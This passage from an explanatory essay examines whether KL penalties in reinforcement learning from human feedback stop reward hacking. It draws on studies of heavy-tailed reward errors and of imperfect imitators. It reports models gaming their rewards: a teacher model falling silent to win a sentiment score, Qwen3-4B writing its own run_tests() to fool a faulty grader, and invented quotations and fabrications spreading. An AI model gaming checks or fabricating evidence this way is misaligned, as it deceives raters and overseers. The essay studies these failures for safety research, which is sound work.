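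With heavy tails, a model can therefore earn a huge reward while staying very close to the starting model and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. With light tails, they prove that weakening the penalty can make true quality as high as one likes, provided that error and quality are independent and quality has no upper limit.

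To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, then used a search algorithm to look for strings with very high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one set of results was ambiguous. The best string from the search was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. With the same divergence, a model could learn to use a tactic in every answer if the starting model used it once in 600,000 answers.

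This makes bizarre strings less of a worry, but it offers little protection against ordinary manipulation. In the running example, an answer either gets the bonus for an invented quotation or doesn't, so no error is extreme, yet the quotation still spreads. Similarly, fabrication increased about sixfold in the Old Bailey experiment, even though the simulated juror could never be more than 100% certain of guilt, which ruled out extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues' favourable result also requires error to be independent of quality, which they say doesn't seem to hold in practice. That condition fails when a rater gives extra credit to a quotation that supports a wrong answer.

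Kwa and colleagues worry that future reward sources may have heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes measuring distance by the Rényi divergence, under which extreme rewards raise an answer's probability much less steeply than under the tilt formula. For a broad class of reward distributions, this prevents a model from gaining unlimited reward within a fixed budget. The proposal addresses extreme rewards, but half a point of extra reward is enough to make an invented quotation spread.

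### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to people

The argument for a strong penalty also assumes that a model close to the starting model is close to the people the starting model imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) disputes this, although Michael Cohen and his co-author Marcus Hutter had earlier defended pure imitation as probably safe. KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Pretraining makes the divergence from people to the starting model small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the trained model to the starting model small. Together, these are not enough to keep the trained model close to people.

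Suppose nobody in the pretraining text ever invented a guidebook quotation, but the model does so 1% of the time because it has not learned to rule it out. If it otherwise matches people, the divergence from people to the model is only 0.01 nats, so it seems an almost perfect imitator. A trained model that always invents a quotation is 4.6 nats from the starting model but infinitely far from the people, because they never invent one.

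The difficulty is greatest in situations unlike anything in the training data. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of what people do and favours simple ones. One explanation is that people will behave as usual until some new event, and then do whatever earns the most reward. No past behaviour is evidence against this explanation, so the learner has to give it some probability, which reinforcement learning can amplify. The KL divergence required, in nats, depends mainly on how simply one can describe the event and the reward. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that remain unprecedented, and that number falls extremely slowly.

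Real language models are not ideal learners, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. Mixtral, a purely pretrained model, played both a teacher and a student in conversation. The researchers trained only the teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive, and capped its divergence at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored its replies gave each silence a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more silences. With a cap of 10 nats, it stayed silent less reliably.

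If it takes 10 nats of KL divergence to make a behaviour universal, its base rate is about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The trained model's behaviour was probably further from people's than from its starting model's, and a tight limit on divergence had not kept it human-like.

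Most of the teacher's KL divergence came from its first few replies, because once a conversation contains several silences, further silence is more likely under the starting model. The same could happen in a long deception. If each of six moves has a 10% chance given the previous ones, making all six certain requires a divergence of 13.8 nats. If the first has a 10% chance but each later move has a 90% chance, because the model tends to continue a deception it has begun, the total is only 2.8 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence rather than the average per token, which shrinks as a conversation gets longer.

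Their alternative is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the people it imitates. Suppose three such models put the chance of an invented quotation at 1%, 0.1% and zero. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero, so any finite limit on KL divergence from the imitator rules it out. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help the rest of the time. If one of the plausible models is correct, the imitator never makes an action more likely than people would, so a model close to the imitator is also close to people.

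Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it could limit a system's abilities. It would also be only as honest as the people it imitates. If they flatter in 1% of their answers, the imitator may do so too, and a divergence of 4.6 nats from it could still make flattery universal. Protecting raters from a tactic this way would require demonstrators who never use it, which rules out most of the text language models learn from.

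### An exploit that the starting model did not show

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty on an exploit that never appeared in the starting model's measured answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, which already followed instructions, on programming problems with a faulty grader. Each problem mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model wrote its own version and that version ran without an error, the grader gave it the same reward as a correct solution. They measured how often the model used this trick to get rewarded for a wrong program.

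| Training method | Exploit rate | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0% | 38.0% |
| No penalty | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| KL penalty | 0% | 40.7% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 0.2% | 44.2% |

The ordinary KL penalty eliminated the exploit, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 7.4 without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change. The size of the difference is uncertain because the unpenalised model's accuracy varied by about six points between runs and did not improve at all under another system prompt (the standing instructions given before a problem).

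It is also unclear whether the model discovered the exploit during training or already used it rarely and training amplified it. The starting model's score of zero comes from 150 test problems under each of four system prompts. If the researchers drew one answer per problem under each prompt, the exploit could still have appeared in 0.5% of the starting model's answers. Training sampled 16 answers to each problem, so it would soon have found an exploit that common.

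The tilt formula doesn't explain why the penalty worked so well. A successful exploit earned 3 points more than a failed solution, and the penalty's weight, β, was 0.05, so the gap was 60β. At the formula's optimum, the exploit would be common on problems the model couldn't solve, even if its base rate were one in 10^26. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so the comparison is rough, but the penalty probably kept the exploit from becoming common within the 200 updates, and it might have become common in a longer run.

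The persona-preserving penalty kept nearly all the accuracy gain. The model trained under a system prompt describing an expert programmer, but the penalty measured how far its behaviour without a system prompt had moved from the starting model's. It could therefore change more freely as a programmer while its default character stayed much the same. Even at a fifth of the main weight, the penalty held the exploit rate to 0.7% or less under ordinary prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

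Zhao and colleagues suggest that this penalty suppresses the exploit because the default character rarely produces it. By the same reasoning, it should work less well against flattery or bluffing, which a default assistant may already use quite often, but they did not test their method on either in reinforcement learning. The Old Bailey prosecutors were trained with a KL penalty and their fabrications still multiplied, but the penalty's weight was only 0.01 and the task was different. A fairer comparison would be to train a model with the same KL weight on two tactics that earn the same reward, one with a base rate of about 1% and the other too rare to appear in thousands of samples.
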